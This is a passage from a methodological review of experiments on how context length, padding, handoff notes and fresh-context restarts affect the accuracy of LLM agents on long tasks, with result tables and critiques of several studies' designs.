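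In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail on padded problems because they can't find the facts. They put the facts at the beginning of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the problems perfectly with or without the essays, but adding the essays lowered its accuracy from 63% to 39%.

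The recitations show that the model could find the text when told to copy it, but not that it used the text properly when solving the problem in a different prompt. Du and colleagues also had a model recite the relevant text first and then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only the recitation. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to its unpadded score of 70.6%. The model could therefore still do the mathematics, and removing the padding restored most of the lost accuracy.

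Du and colleagues then made the padding less distracting. They replaced the essays with whitespace, moved the whitespace in front of the facts to put the facts next to the question, and finally masked the padding so the model could not attend to it. The table gives the change in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each kind of padding.

| Task | Accuracy without padding | Essays in between | Whitespace in between | Whitespace in front | Masked tokens in between |
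|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed variables | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |

Moving the facts next to the question cut the loss on the addition task from 48 points to 20, so the distance between the facts and the question caused much of the harm. The move made almost no difference on the exam or the mathematics. The remaining losses of 7 to 20 points in the fourth column are the study's best evidence that length itself harmed this model. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences between columns may be noise.

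Whitespace padding mostly hurt larger commercial models less. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on a task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics at 30,000 tokens. The exception was Claude, whose exam accuracy fell from 82% to 15%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude probably stopped answering in the required format. The published figures for Claude are also identical on two tasks, which suggests a copying error.

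### What kind of text to add

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* argues against treating either blank text or masked text as a neutral filler. It reproduced the losses from masking on the exam, but on a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens of filler, accuracy was 96–99% when the model could see the filler and 48–54% when a mask hid it. A mask removes the words but leaves their positions empty, which creates a kind of gap between the facts and the question that was absent from the model's training. The drop in accuracy under masking therefore doesn't measure the effect of length.

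Whitespace can also be unnatural input, and no single type of filler does the least harm to every model. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on the exam without padding, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of ordinary neutral prose, and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. In Du and colleagues' experiments, whitespace harmed Llama-3.1-8B less than prose did.

If a model keeps its accuracy with at least one filler of a given length, that length alone is not enough to cause failures on that task. A drop in accuracy with one filler is much weaker evidence that the length is enough, since something peculiar to that filler may have caused the drop. Testers should therefore try several kinds of filler and report the range of results.

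Repetition is one such peculiarity. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) initially reported that a Claude Sonnet model's responses drifted as the context grew, when the context was filled with repeated copies of a block of bureaucratic prose. When varied prose of the same total length replaced the copies, the drift disappeared, up to 150,000 tokens. The second result is weaker than it sounds because all the distances reported for it equal √ln 2, the maximum of a common measure of the difference between two distributions, so the measure may have been unable to show a change.

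A label can also make padding easier to ignore. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) added simple sentences about the sky and the sun to each of the items that a model had to process in one prompt. It also marked where the irrelevant text ended, whereas an agent's history has no such markers. The padding more than doubled the context length, but success rates stayed about the same when the number of items was held constant.

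It is hard to guess which text will distract a model. Levy and colleagues expected passages from books to be easier to ignore than paragraphs resembling the relevant ones, but for most models the book passages hurt performance more. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI, tested 18 models on finding one sentence in a long text. The models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays.

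Chroma also distinguishes irrelevant text from distractors, which are on topic but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and the drop grew with input length. Distractors are realistic, since a coding agent's history may contain several versions of the same function, but they don't isolate the effect of length because they add the work of comparing candidates.

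The same objection applies to the comparison in Chroma's report that comes closest to practical use. Models answered 306 questions about past chats, given either only the relevant passages (about 300 tokens) or the whole chat history (about 113,000 tokens). All the models did much better with the short version, and a gap remained when they could reason before answering. The Claude models had the largest gap, largely because they often declined to answer when they were unsure. But the long version also requires the model to find the relevant passages, as Chroma acknowledges, and it sometimes contains distractors. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of selecting the right passages for the model, which includes more than the effect of length.

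### Where to put it, and whose text to use

Padding can come before the task, after it, or between its parts. In Levy and colleagues' tests, accuracy was often highest when the relevant paragraphs came last and fell most when padding separated them. But Chroma found no notable effect of position in its sentence-finding task, perhaps because there was only one fact to find. An agent's instructions usually come first and the record of its run accumulates after them, so padding placed after the task is closer to natural conditions.

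The context in a real run also consists of many turns, most of them the agent's own work. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on the same problems presented alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, and as the second question in a chat that had begun with a different problem. On a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 78.3% alone, 57.6% after Shakespeare and 72.5% as a second question. Gemma 4 31B lost more accuracy from the earlier question than from Shakespeare, scoring 84.1% alone, 82.6% after Shakespeare and 78.5% as a second question. The two kinds of history probably differed in length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turns, but it does show that how robust a model appears can depend on the type of padding.

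The models also reasoned less when the prompt contained other material. On olympiad mathematics, Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 28,771 tokens of reasoning when a problem was posed alone and 16,415 when it followed text from Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. To test whether the padding itself shortened the reasoning, Rodionov and colleagues took pieces of nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, cut the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue with different amounts of padding. The padding made the model less likely to check its answer again, and it ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without padding, 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000.

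In repeated runs of selected olympiad problems, accuracy fell mainly on problems of medium or high difficulty. A padding test that uses only easy problems, chosen because the model reliably solves them without padding, may therefore find little harm even if the same padding would considerably reduce accuracy on harder problems.

Padding the context with the agent's own past work is more realistic, but it can introduce self-conditioning and unfinished plans that the agent tries to continue. Editing out the mistakes, as in the running-sum experiment, still leaves a pattern of behavior that the agent may copy.

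### Padding agent tasks

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested agents that use simulated tools to complete short tasks, and added padding to their prompts. Each task was in its easiest version, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. The tools and required actions stayed the same, so this test separates length from difficulty better than the other agent tests described here. With 200,000 random tokens after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, although it officially accepts 2 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points, but its listed maximum is 128,000 tokens, so it may not have received all the padding.

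Hadeliya and colleagues also compared types of padding. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles on the task's topic, random tokens and, lowest, descriptions of other tasks. The last type adds work, because the agent has to figure out which task to carry out. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance declined more slowly when the random text came before the task than after it. Both comparisons used harmful requests, on which refusals also lower the score, so they are weaker evidence about ability than the results on harmless tasks.

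Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on real websites in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*. They split each task into two linked parts. An agent might first look for hotels near an airport and later be asked for restaurants near "that airport", so it had to remember which airport the first part mentioned. Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated web tasks until the context reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. Without these records, o4-mini completed 46.2% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 44.4%. At 150,000 tokens, these rates fell to 21.2% and 2.7%.

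But the padding also added work. To make it look as if the agent had just finished the last inserted task, the researchers moved its browser to that task's final page. Unlike an unpadded agent, a padded agent therefore started on the wrong website and needed extra steps to get back. Those steps matter because most failures occurred when the agent reached its step limit. The padded agent also had to search for the earlier task among the inserted ones.

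The study's breakdown shows that returning to the right site matters. Across the padded runs, Claude 3.7 returned to the right site in 52% of cases and completed the task in 25%. It therefore succeeded about half the time once it had returned, no worse than the 40–50% that agents achieved without padding. GPT-4.1 returned in only 28% of cases and succeeded in a quarter of those, well below its unpadded rate. Agents may have returned more often on easier tasks, which would inflate these conditional rates. An unpadded run that starts on the wrong website would be a better comparison.

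Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, lengthened the context by enlarging the environment. The request stays the same, for instance to collect all final exams from a course website and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet, but the number of courses, announcements and messages grows. They measured an environment's size by how many tokens of information the agent would need to read, from 8,000 to 256,000. They say this increases context length without changing what the task requires, but their counts of tool calls show that agents also had more work to do when there was more data.

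| Size of environment (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5: success | Claude Opus 4.5: tool calls | GPT-5.2: success | GPT-5.2: tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0% | 21.0 | 72.0% | 23.8 |
| 64,000 | 65.3% | 46.0 | 52.0% | 41.1 |
| 128,000 | 34.0% | 77.7 | 38.7% | 48.2 |
| 256,000 | 14.7% | 93.9 | 21.3% | 42.4 |

The extra calls alone do not explain the decline. If the risk of failure per call had stayed the same as in the smallest environment, Claude Opus 4.5 would have succeeded about 91% of the time with 46 calls, instead of 65%. But the remaining gap may not be an effect of length, because a larger environment also has more exceptions to notice and more records to keep apart. In the largest environments, Claude's runs far exceeded its limit of 200,000 tokens. The software then deleted the oldest text, and the agent had to repeat calls to recover it.

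One of Zeng and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. An agent had to find every product in an online shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. They attribute this to the long output, which they think led the model to treat the first 100 products as the full list. But an agent that always read only the first page would also fail here, and would succeed in a shop with 80 products, so the failure could occur without any effect of context length. LOCA-bench is a good test of how agents cope with larger amounts of data, but it is not a padded-context control, because the data are part of the task.

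### A short block that breaks a counter

Serval used padding to find which part of a model's work fails. The model received a ledger of 400 entries, one at a time. Each entry contained a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model had to number the entry, write the code in capitals, add the two numbers and copy the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The history kept the model's own answers, including wrong ones, and Serval scored each component separately. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, with 20 runs on each of two machines.

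Without padding, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. Local processing (the code and the sum) stayed roughly stable, although the data do not rule out a modest rise in errors. Duplicate recognition got clearly worse. The per-step chance of a first error rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards on one machine, and the result was almost the same on the other.

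This rise does not show that the model became worse at the same work. Repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier could only occur late in the run, and the model missed many of those. The miss rate did not rise for repeats of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, which occurred throughout the run. The model also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times after step 200, when it had far more codes to confuse them with, and once before that. The design cannot separate the effect of having more codes from the effect of a longer context.

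Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant prose and invented codes before every entry. The counter failed in all 20 runs on each machine, and on one of them 63% of lines had a wrong number. Local processing did not change detectably. Errors occurred on 0.77% of the relevant steps without the block and 0.58% with it. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the data from the other machine are consistent with an increase of up to about 60%, but the effect on the counter was far larger.

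Length is a poor explanation for the counting errors. The padding block appeared only in the current message, so it never accumulated in the history. At step 100 it lengthened the median prompt from about 5,860 tokens to 6,668. An unpadded run passes that size soon afterwards as entries and answers accumulate, and it continues to step 400 without a counting error. A shorter block, which listed the codes seen so far, broke the counter earlier, at a median of step 18 compared with step 114 for the longer block.

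Serval first took this difference to mean that the block's content mattered, since the shorter block contained codes from the ledger. To test this, he built a block with the same layout but with codes that never occurred in the ledger. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 19 of 20 runs with each block, and at about the same point. The ratio of the two per-step failure rates was 0.91 (95% interval 0.34 to 2.5), and that interval is too wide to establish either a difference or equivalence. Serval withdrew the claim about content. The layout may be responsible, but the experiment did not establish that either.

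A final experiment tested whether a reminder could repair the counter. In each version, the model completed 200 steps with the same 20 sets of entries and the irrelevant block before every message. One version added a short reminder of the last correct number just before each message. Another replaced the reminder with neutral text of the same number of tokens.

| Added before each message | Runs with a counting error | Lines with a wrong number |
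|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block only | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and correct number | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text | 19 of 20 | 43% |

The prompts in the last two rows had almost the same length, so length cannot explain the difference in their results. The likely reason is that the reminder included the correct number, though its wording also differed from the neutral text. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which the counter failed, 8 returned to the correct number for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The tester's software supplied the correct number, which a real agent would have to get from a reliable source outside the model.

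These findings depended on scoring the components separately. Serval's original scoring gave each line only one error label, so a line with both a wrong number and a wrong sum was labeled only as a wrong number. This hid half of the local processing errors under the irrelevant block on one machine, and made padding seem to improve local processing. A test that recorded only whether the whole line was correct would not have shown the difference.

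The experiments used a small model with compressed weights, without thinking, on a single artificial task, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026. Still, many agents receive retrieved notes or repeated instructions before each message, and in this test even repeating the ledger's own rules broke the counter in 6 of 8 runs on one machine. An experimenter who varied only the amount of such text could easily mistake the disruption for an effect of length.

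### From a padding effect to the decline in a natural run

A padding effect shows that adding a particular kind and amount of text can hurt performance on a particular task, but not how much of the decline in a natural run is due to length. In Kim and colleagues' study of web applications, as the number of features to restore rose from one to eight, the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens and average success across nine models fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Most of the growth in prompt size had occurred by four features, but success kept falling after that. Among runs with similar prompt sizes, success also tended to fall as the number of features rose. These comparisons are observational, but they suggest that context length was not the main cause of the decline.

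Suppose a tester added 60,000 tokens of unrelated text to the one-feature tasks and success fell from 83% to 75%. This 8-point drop would not establish how much of the 60 points lost is due to length, because the effect on a chain of eight features could vary widely. If every feature in the chain suffered the same proportional loss, the chance of completing all eight would fall by more than half, since (0.75/0.83)^8 is about 0.44. The loss would be smaller if the harm began only as the context filled up. It could be close to zero if the agent's own record is easier to handle than unrelated text, or if the facts in that record offset the harm.

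A padding effect of zero also does not show that context length has no effect in a natural run. An agent may easily ignore the text of a novel in its context and still confuse two versions of a file it edited an hour earlier. Measuring that effect requires varying the length of the agent's own history.

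## Fresh-context restarts: removing the history and keeping the work

A fresh-context restart removes an agent's own text from its context, whereas a padded-context control adds foreign text. The tester interrupts the agent partway through a task, clears the history it has built up and leaves its work in place. If a coding agent has repaired four of six files, the restarted agent finds those four repaired but begins with a new, short context. If restarted agents finish the task more often than agents that continue with their full history, something in that history was hurting performance.

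### The branched experiment

The ideal version has six steps.

1. Start a run and stop it at step *k*, chosen in advance.
2. Save the complete history and the environment, including files, databases and running programs.
3. Make several identical copies of the saved environment.
4. In one copy, let the agent continue with its full history. In the others, start the same model in a new context that holds the original task and a handoff note, which tells it what has been done and what remains.
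5. Allow every branch the same number of further steps, and apply the same final test.
6. Repeat each branch many times, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. Then repeat the whole procedure on many tasks and at several values of *k*.

The result is a difference between two success rates on identical remaining work:

restart effect at step k = P(success, fresh context, saved state) − P(success, full history, saved state)

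Every branch starts from the same half-finished job, so neither task difficulty nor reverse causation can explain a difference between branches. Comparing long and short runs in agent logs does not rule out either explanation.

Comparing the effects of restarts at different points in a run is harder because the remaining work also differs. *Reach or Solve?* (2026), which handed half-finished tasks from one model to another, notes that after the same number of actions, one run may be a single action from success and another ten. It therefore matched saved states by the number of actions still needed, in environments that could be replayed. A tester who wants to know whether restarts help more at step 80 than at step 20 needs to adjust for the remaining work in a similar way.

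Saving the environment is easy when it is a folder of files but difficult when it is a live website. In *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) restored simulated planning tasks by replaying the recorded tool calls, and checked that the tools returned the same results before letting the branches diverge. The branches should also receive the same information, except for the difference being tested. In a recovery experiment, *AgentRewind* (2026) started two branches from identical copies of a failed run's context and files. Both received the same record of the failure, but only one could return to an earlier point.

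### What else a restart changes

A restart removes facts along with text. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, tested this with a simulated job in which a small model moved 10, 50 or 200 database tables. After an interruption, the model had to state the job's identifier, the number of tables moved, the next table and a setting it had discovered during the job. With its full history, it got all four right in at least 19 of 20 runs at every length. With only a note it had written for a reader who couldn't see the conversation, it got all four right in 20 of 20 runs after 10 tables, 15 after 50 and 1 after 200. In 17 of the 19 failures at 200 tables, only the number of tables moved was missing.

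When Hunt and colleagues told the model which four facts to write down, its notes worked every time and cut the prompt at 200 tables from about 8,300 tokens to 640. The experiment tested recall, not the remaining work. However, the loss from a poor note grew with the length of the history, so restarts could look worse at later points even if the harm from a long context was also growing.

A restart also hides the agent's earlier mistakes. This should reduce self-conditioning, but it also removes the record of what didn't work. Chen and colleagues measured the net effect for five models on tasks such as choosing courses and planning travel. From each saved state, they continued the run with a block of failed attempts left in the history, replaced by a short summary, or deleted. Deletion lowered the success rate for all five models, from 96.3% to 73.0% for Qwen3-4B but only from 91.9% to 90.1%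 for Hunyuan-A13B. Replacing the attempts with a summary also lowered the success rate for every model, and for four of the five it did so more than deletion.

These results favor keeping the record partly because Chen and colleagues selected tasks that the models had already solved with their full history. The value of a record can also change quickly. In one Qwen3-8B run, deleting six failed checks at step 15 made all five continuations fail, but deleting the same checks at any tested point from step 17 onwards caused no failures.

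A restarted agent may also need extra steps to work out the current state of the task. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks, froze its files and let a new agent take over. The table gives the results when both agents used the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. In the table, an event is one action or one tool result.

| What the new agent received besides the task and files | Tasks solved | Median events | Prompt tokens over the run |
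|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Full record of the earlier run | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million |
| Summary in prose | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 million |
| Notes with fixed headings | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million |

Without any history, the new agent needed about twice as many events. The effect on tasks solved was smaller, partly because at 61 of the 181 points the first agent had already solved the task and the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. Under a strict step limit, the extra exploration could cause failures.

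With the full record, the first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note. All three models that KC and Budathoki tested as successors still had their highest solve rate with the full record. Any harm from the extra length was therefore smaller than the benefit of the extra information, although for Qwen the differences between the record and the notes are too small to rank them reliably.

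Finally, the note can mislead the successor. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has made a payment but hasn't yet delivered the receipt. A successor that starts over may pay twice, and one that sees the successful payment may declare the task finished. An accurate note reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), the successor repeated a change of address in two of the 114 continuations whose notes recorded the change as complete.

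### Five branches that separate the causes

Comparing a full history with an agent's own note mixes all these effects. Separating them takes at least five branches from each saved state:

- **Full history:** the agent continues as before.
- **Corrected history:** the agent sees a history of the same length in which the tester has corrected its mistakes.
- **Own note:** the agent starts afresh with a note it wrote before the interruption.
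- **Exact note:** the agent starts afresh with a complete and correct note from the tester.
- **Padded note:** the agent receives the exact note plus enough neutral text to restore the old context length.

The files must be the same in every branch. If the tester corrects the history to show a working function but leaves the bug in the file, the agent has a new contradiction to resolve. The tester should therefore correct only mistakes that left no trace in the files, or repair the files in all five branches.

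The table gives an example with invented success rates: 50% with the full history, 56% with the corrected history, 50% with the agent's own note, 68% with the exact note, and 60% with the padded note.

| Comparison | Invented difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected history minus full history | +6 points | The net harm from seeing its own mistakes |
| Padded note minus corrected history | +4 points | The net effect of replacing the history's content with a note, at equal length |
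| Exact note minus padded note | +8 points | The harm from context length |
| Own note minus exact note | −18 points | The loss from an imperfect note |

The four differences add up to zero, which is the difference between the agent's own note and its full history. A tester who ran only those two branches would see 50% in both and might conclude that context length doesn't matter. In this example, the long context lowers the result by 8 points, but the poor note hides the benefit of removing it.

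Two of the estimates are net effects, because correcting a mistake also removes the warning that an approach failed, and replacing the history with a note spares the agent from searching through old versions of files but may also remove details the tester considered unimportant. The comparison between the exact and padded notes is the cleanest, since only the neutral text differs. It is a padded-context control on a half-finished task, so the choice of filler matters here too, and the result may not carry over to the agent's own text.

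An exact note should contain only what a careful reader could learn from the history, with no new plan and no answers. Serval's reminder of the last correct number was a note of this kind, containing a single fact. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 739 synthetic tasks that it took over partway through. It met every requirement in 57.9% of tasks with the full history, 52.1% with structured notes and 42.8% with a prose summary. When the researchers supplied the exact target state, the rate rose to 85.3%. But that version contained values the agent was supposed to work out, so the 27-point gain over the full history doesn't measure the harm from a long history.

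The experiment also requires many runs. A tester needs about 560 independent runs per branch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 68% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same saved states in both branches can reduce this number, but many repetitions from a few states provide little evidence about other tasks.

### Mittal's test of shortened histories

Mittal's September 2026 study tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. It included 10,664 runs by six open models with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters and three commercial models. The four families of tasks were updating account balances, following one variable through a series of assignments, applying edits to a short string, and using a tool to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed the next.

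For the first three families, Mittal presented the same operations in three ways and measured how fast success fell as the number of operations rose from 2 to 32. Each slope is the change in the log-odds of success per doubling of the number of operations. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a slope of −0.44 means that each doubling multiplies the odds by e^(−0.44), or about 0.64.

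| Condition | What the model received | Slope per doubling | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with recent turns and some carried-over state | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| "Padded" | All operations in one prompt | −0.40 | 0.67 |

A model with 80% success would drop to about 72% after one doubling in the natural condition and 67% in the compressed one. The difference between the two slopes is statistically significant (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶). Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not context length, drives the decline.

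The compressed condition can't support this conclusion because it removed information as well as text. Mittal attributes the steeper decline to the models losing the support of their earlier reasoning. That loss could hide the benefit of a shorter context, as the poor note does in the invented example. The histories were also short. Thirty-two simple operations produce only a small fraction of the context that a coding agent accumulates, so there was little length to remove.

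The "padded" condition contains the same operations without the separate turns, so it tests whether the turn structure matters. Success was lower from the start, but the slope was close to that of the natural condition. The difference in slope was not statistically significant (p = 0.51), which doesn't establish that the slopes are equal. Neither comparison varies context length while holding the operations, the turns and the available information fixed.

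The fourth family, the only one in which the models chose their own tool calls, wasn't part of this comparison. In that family, seven of the nine models succeeded every time on chains of two links, but none succeeded more than 33% of the time on chains of sixteen. The published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs for each combination of model and length. Longer chains had both more steps and longer histories, so these results don't separate their effects.

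Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising risk of failure. However, models in the study rarely recovered after an error. If a wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, accuracy will fall over the run even when the risk of a first error stays constant.

The paper's projections for longer tasks don't follow from its reported average step reliability of 0.61, which would give about 2% success at 8 steps (0.61^8), not the published 42%. The other projections are 36% for 15 steps, 33% for 20, 30% for 30 and 24% for 100. No single reliability fits them all, because 42% at 8 steps requires about 0.90 per step and 24% at 100 steps requires about 0.986. Mittal probably averaged the projections over combinations of model and task with very different reliabilities, some of them close to 1. The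 paper assigns these figures to well-known benchmarks based only on their typical number of steps, so they are not usable forecasts for those benchmarks.

The models include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1, all old by late 2026. The study is good evidence that cutting such models' histories in this way hurt their performance on these tasks, and it is a reason not to assume that a shorter context is automatically better.

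### Instructions that arrive over many turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models performed much worse when given their instructions over many turns than when given them all at once. Mittal also cites the study for the observation that models that go wrong don't recover.

The comparison is more about when information arrives than how much of it there is. A model that receives the requirements one at a time may commit to an answer before it has them all, and then build on that answer. In Mittal's tasks, each turn contained an operation the model could complete in full, and the model did best in the turn-by-turn condition. The number of turns therefore has no fixed effect of its own.

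A restart could help find why performance dropped. The tester would stop a conversation after the last instruction, copy all the instructions into a new prompt, and compare the result with that of the continued conversation. If the new prompt restored performance, the amount of work requested could not have been the cause. The remaining possible causes would be the scattered instructions, the model's early answers, and the additional text. Continuing from a history with the early answers corrected would help tell them apart.

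### Shortening the history during a run

Other studies remove parts of the history repeatedly while the agent works. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent open a separate branch for a subtask, such as searching for one fact. When the agent closes the branch, the software deletes the intermediate steps and keeps only a short report of the outcome. This amounts to a series of restarts with notes written by the agent.

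One of their tests comes close to a chain of equally easy tasks. They joined between 1 and 50 easy search questions into a single request that the agent had to answer in one session. The comparison agent kept its full history, with room for a million tokens. The folding agent's advantage over it grew with the number of questions. The folding agent was trained on tasks that needed at most 10 branches, but it used an average of 32.6 branches for 50 questions.

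The questions were separate and easy, so harder steps probably don't explain the growing gap. But besides shortening the context, folding makes the agent divide the work into subtasks and report on each one, which could help it avoid skipping questions. To isolate the effect of deletion, a tester could have the agent open and close the same branches but keep their intermediate steps in its context.

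Sun and colleagues show in their main results how much training matters. They tested one model, Seed-OSS-36B, on 150 search questions and 500 software bugs. The full-history agent could hold 327,000 tokens in context, while the others worked within 32,000 at a time.

| Training | How the agent handled its history | Search questions | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | Full history | 47.8% | 55.2% |
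| No additional training | Summaries | 38.6% | 48.8% |
| No additional training | Folding | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | Full history | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | Summaries | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | Folding | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Reinforcement learning designed for folding | Folding | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Before training, agents that kept the full history did best on both search and bug-fixing tasks. After the same standard training, folding was slightly ahead on search and slightly behind on bug fixing. Folding led clearly on search only after training designed for it, and the agent trained that way also made nearly twice as many tool calls as the trained full-history agent (19.2 against 10.2). An untrained agent may therefore fail to benefit from a restart because it is inexperienced with notes. Additional work may also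 explain part of a trained agent's success.

The best amount of history also seems to depend on the agent. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) present AdaCoM, a method that trains a small second model to edit an agent's context before each step without changing the agent itself. They trained a separate editor for each of four agents, rewarding it when the agent answered search questions correctly, and compared it with an editor trained to summarize the context after every step.

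| Agent | Full history | Summary after every step | AdaCoM | Average context AdaCoM kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% | 1,900 tokens |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.6% | 33.8% | 36.2% | 3,400 tokens |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8% | 32.2% | 36.7% | 5,200 tokens |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 7,000 tokens |

The better an agent did with its full history, the more text its editor learned to keep. Constant summaries helped the three weaker agents and hurt the strongest. Yi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since a fuller history preserves details but can be more than the agent can use reliably. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on four agents and one set of 150 questions. The editor had only 4 billion parameters, so its summaries may also have been too crude for the strongest agent.

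AdaCoM's gains don't measure harm from length either, because in successful runs the editor often maintained a list of requirements, rejected candidates and unproductive searches. This list was especially useful for Kimi-K2, which repeated an average of 42.6% of its tool calls when it had its full history. A tester could add the same list to the full history to see how much of the gain depends on deleting history.

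Even a crude reset that discards older history can raise an agent's accuracy on search tasks. Su, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Is Multimodal*, tested Gemini 3.5 Flash with several ways of handling histories that reached 64,000 tokens. Across four sets of text-based questions, the agent answered 69.0% correctly with its full history, 73.1% with summaries and 73.7% when the software discarded the older history. Most of the gain from discarding came from one set, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 71.3%. On two sets that required searching through images, discarding lowered accuracy, from 27.3% to 24.7% on one and from 23.3% to 21.8% on the other.

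Su and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of resets to repeated attempts. After a reset, an agent that has followed a false lead for 60,000 tokens can start the search again from a different place, which might help even an agent that could read long contexts perfectly. The full-history agent also had a limit of 128,000 tokens, so some of its runs may have ended because they reached that limit. A fairer control would prompt the full-history agent to begin a new search when the other agent resets.

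### Restarts with recent models

None of the experiments described here includes all five branches, and none compares an exact note with the same note padded to the old length. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most useful partial evidence for agents built on recent models. The researchers took 200 search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped one successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions and had another model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then resumed from the saved environment and could use only as many further actions as the original run had needed.

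Across the twelve models that wrote compressed histories, the resumed agents completed 56.7% of tasks on average. With histories written by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, they completed 68.5%. Agents often repeated work until they ran out of actions when a history left something out, and tended to stop too early when it presented a tentative finding as settled.

Average success on search tasks fell from 52.9% when agents were restarted at the first stopping point to 34.6% at the last, while success on coding tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. The amount of history to compress grew in both cases, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's progress survives in its files, whereas a search agent's findings exist mainly in its context. They tested part of this explanation by restarting coding agents without any history.

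| Stopping point | Original files, no history | Saved files, no history | Saved files and compressed history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The saved files added 18 to 56 percentage points. The compressed history made little difference at the first stopping point but added about 14 points at the other two, so even with the work preserved, restarts from those later points depended on a record of what the agent had learned.

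The shortfall from the original 100% does not measure the harm done by compression, because no branch continued from the same points with its full history. Choosing tasks that an agent solved three times in a row partly selects for luck, and some would fail on a fourth attempt. The limit on actions is also strict. Agents that started over with the original files solved fewer than half of the tasks at the first stopping point, where they had about three-quarters of the original number of actions if the limit applied to them in the same way. An agent with its full history might also run out of actions if it took a slightly different route.

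Adding that full-history branch would show the net effect of compression. Measuring the harm from length would also require the exact and padded notes, and longer runs. The coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens in total, so a restart had little length to remove, and the search runs averaged only 35,300.

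## Estimating the risk of failure at each step from run logs

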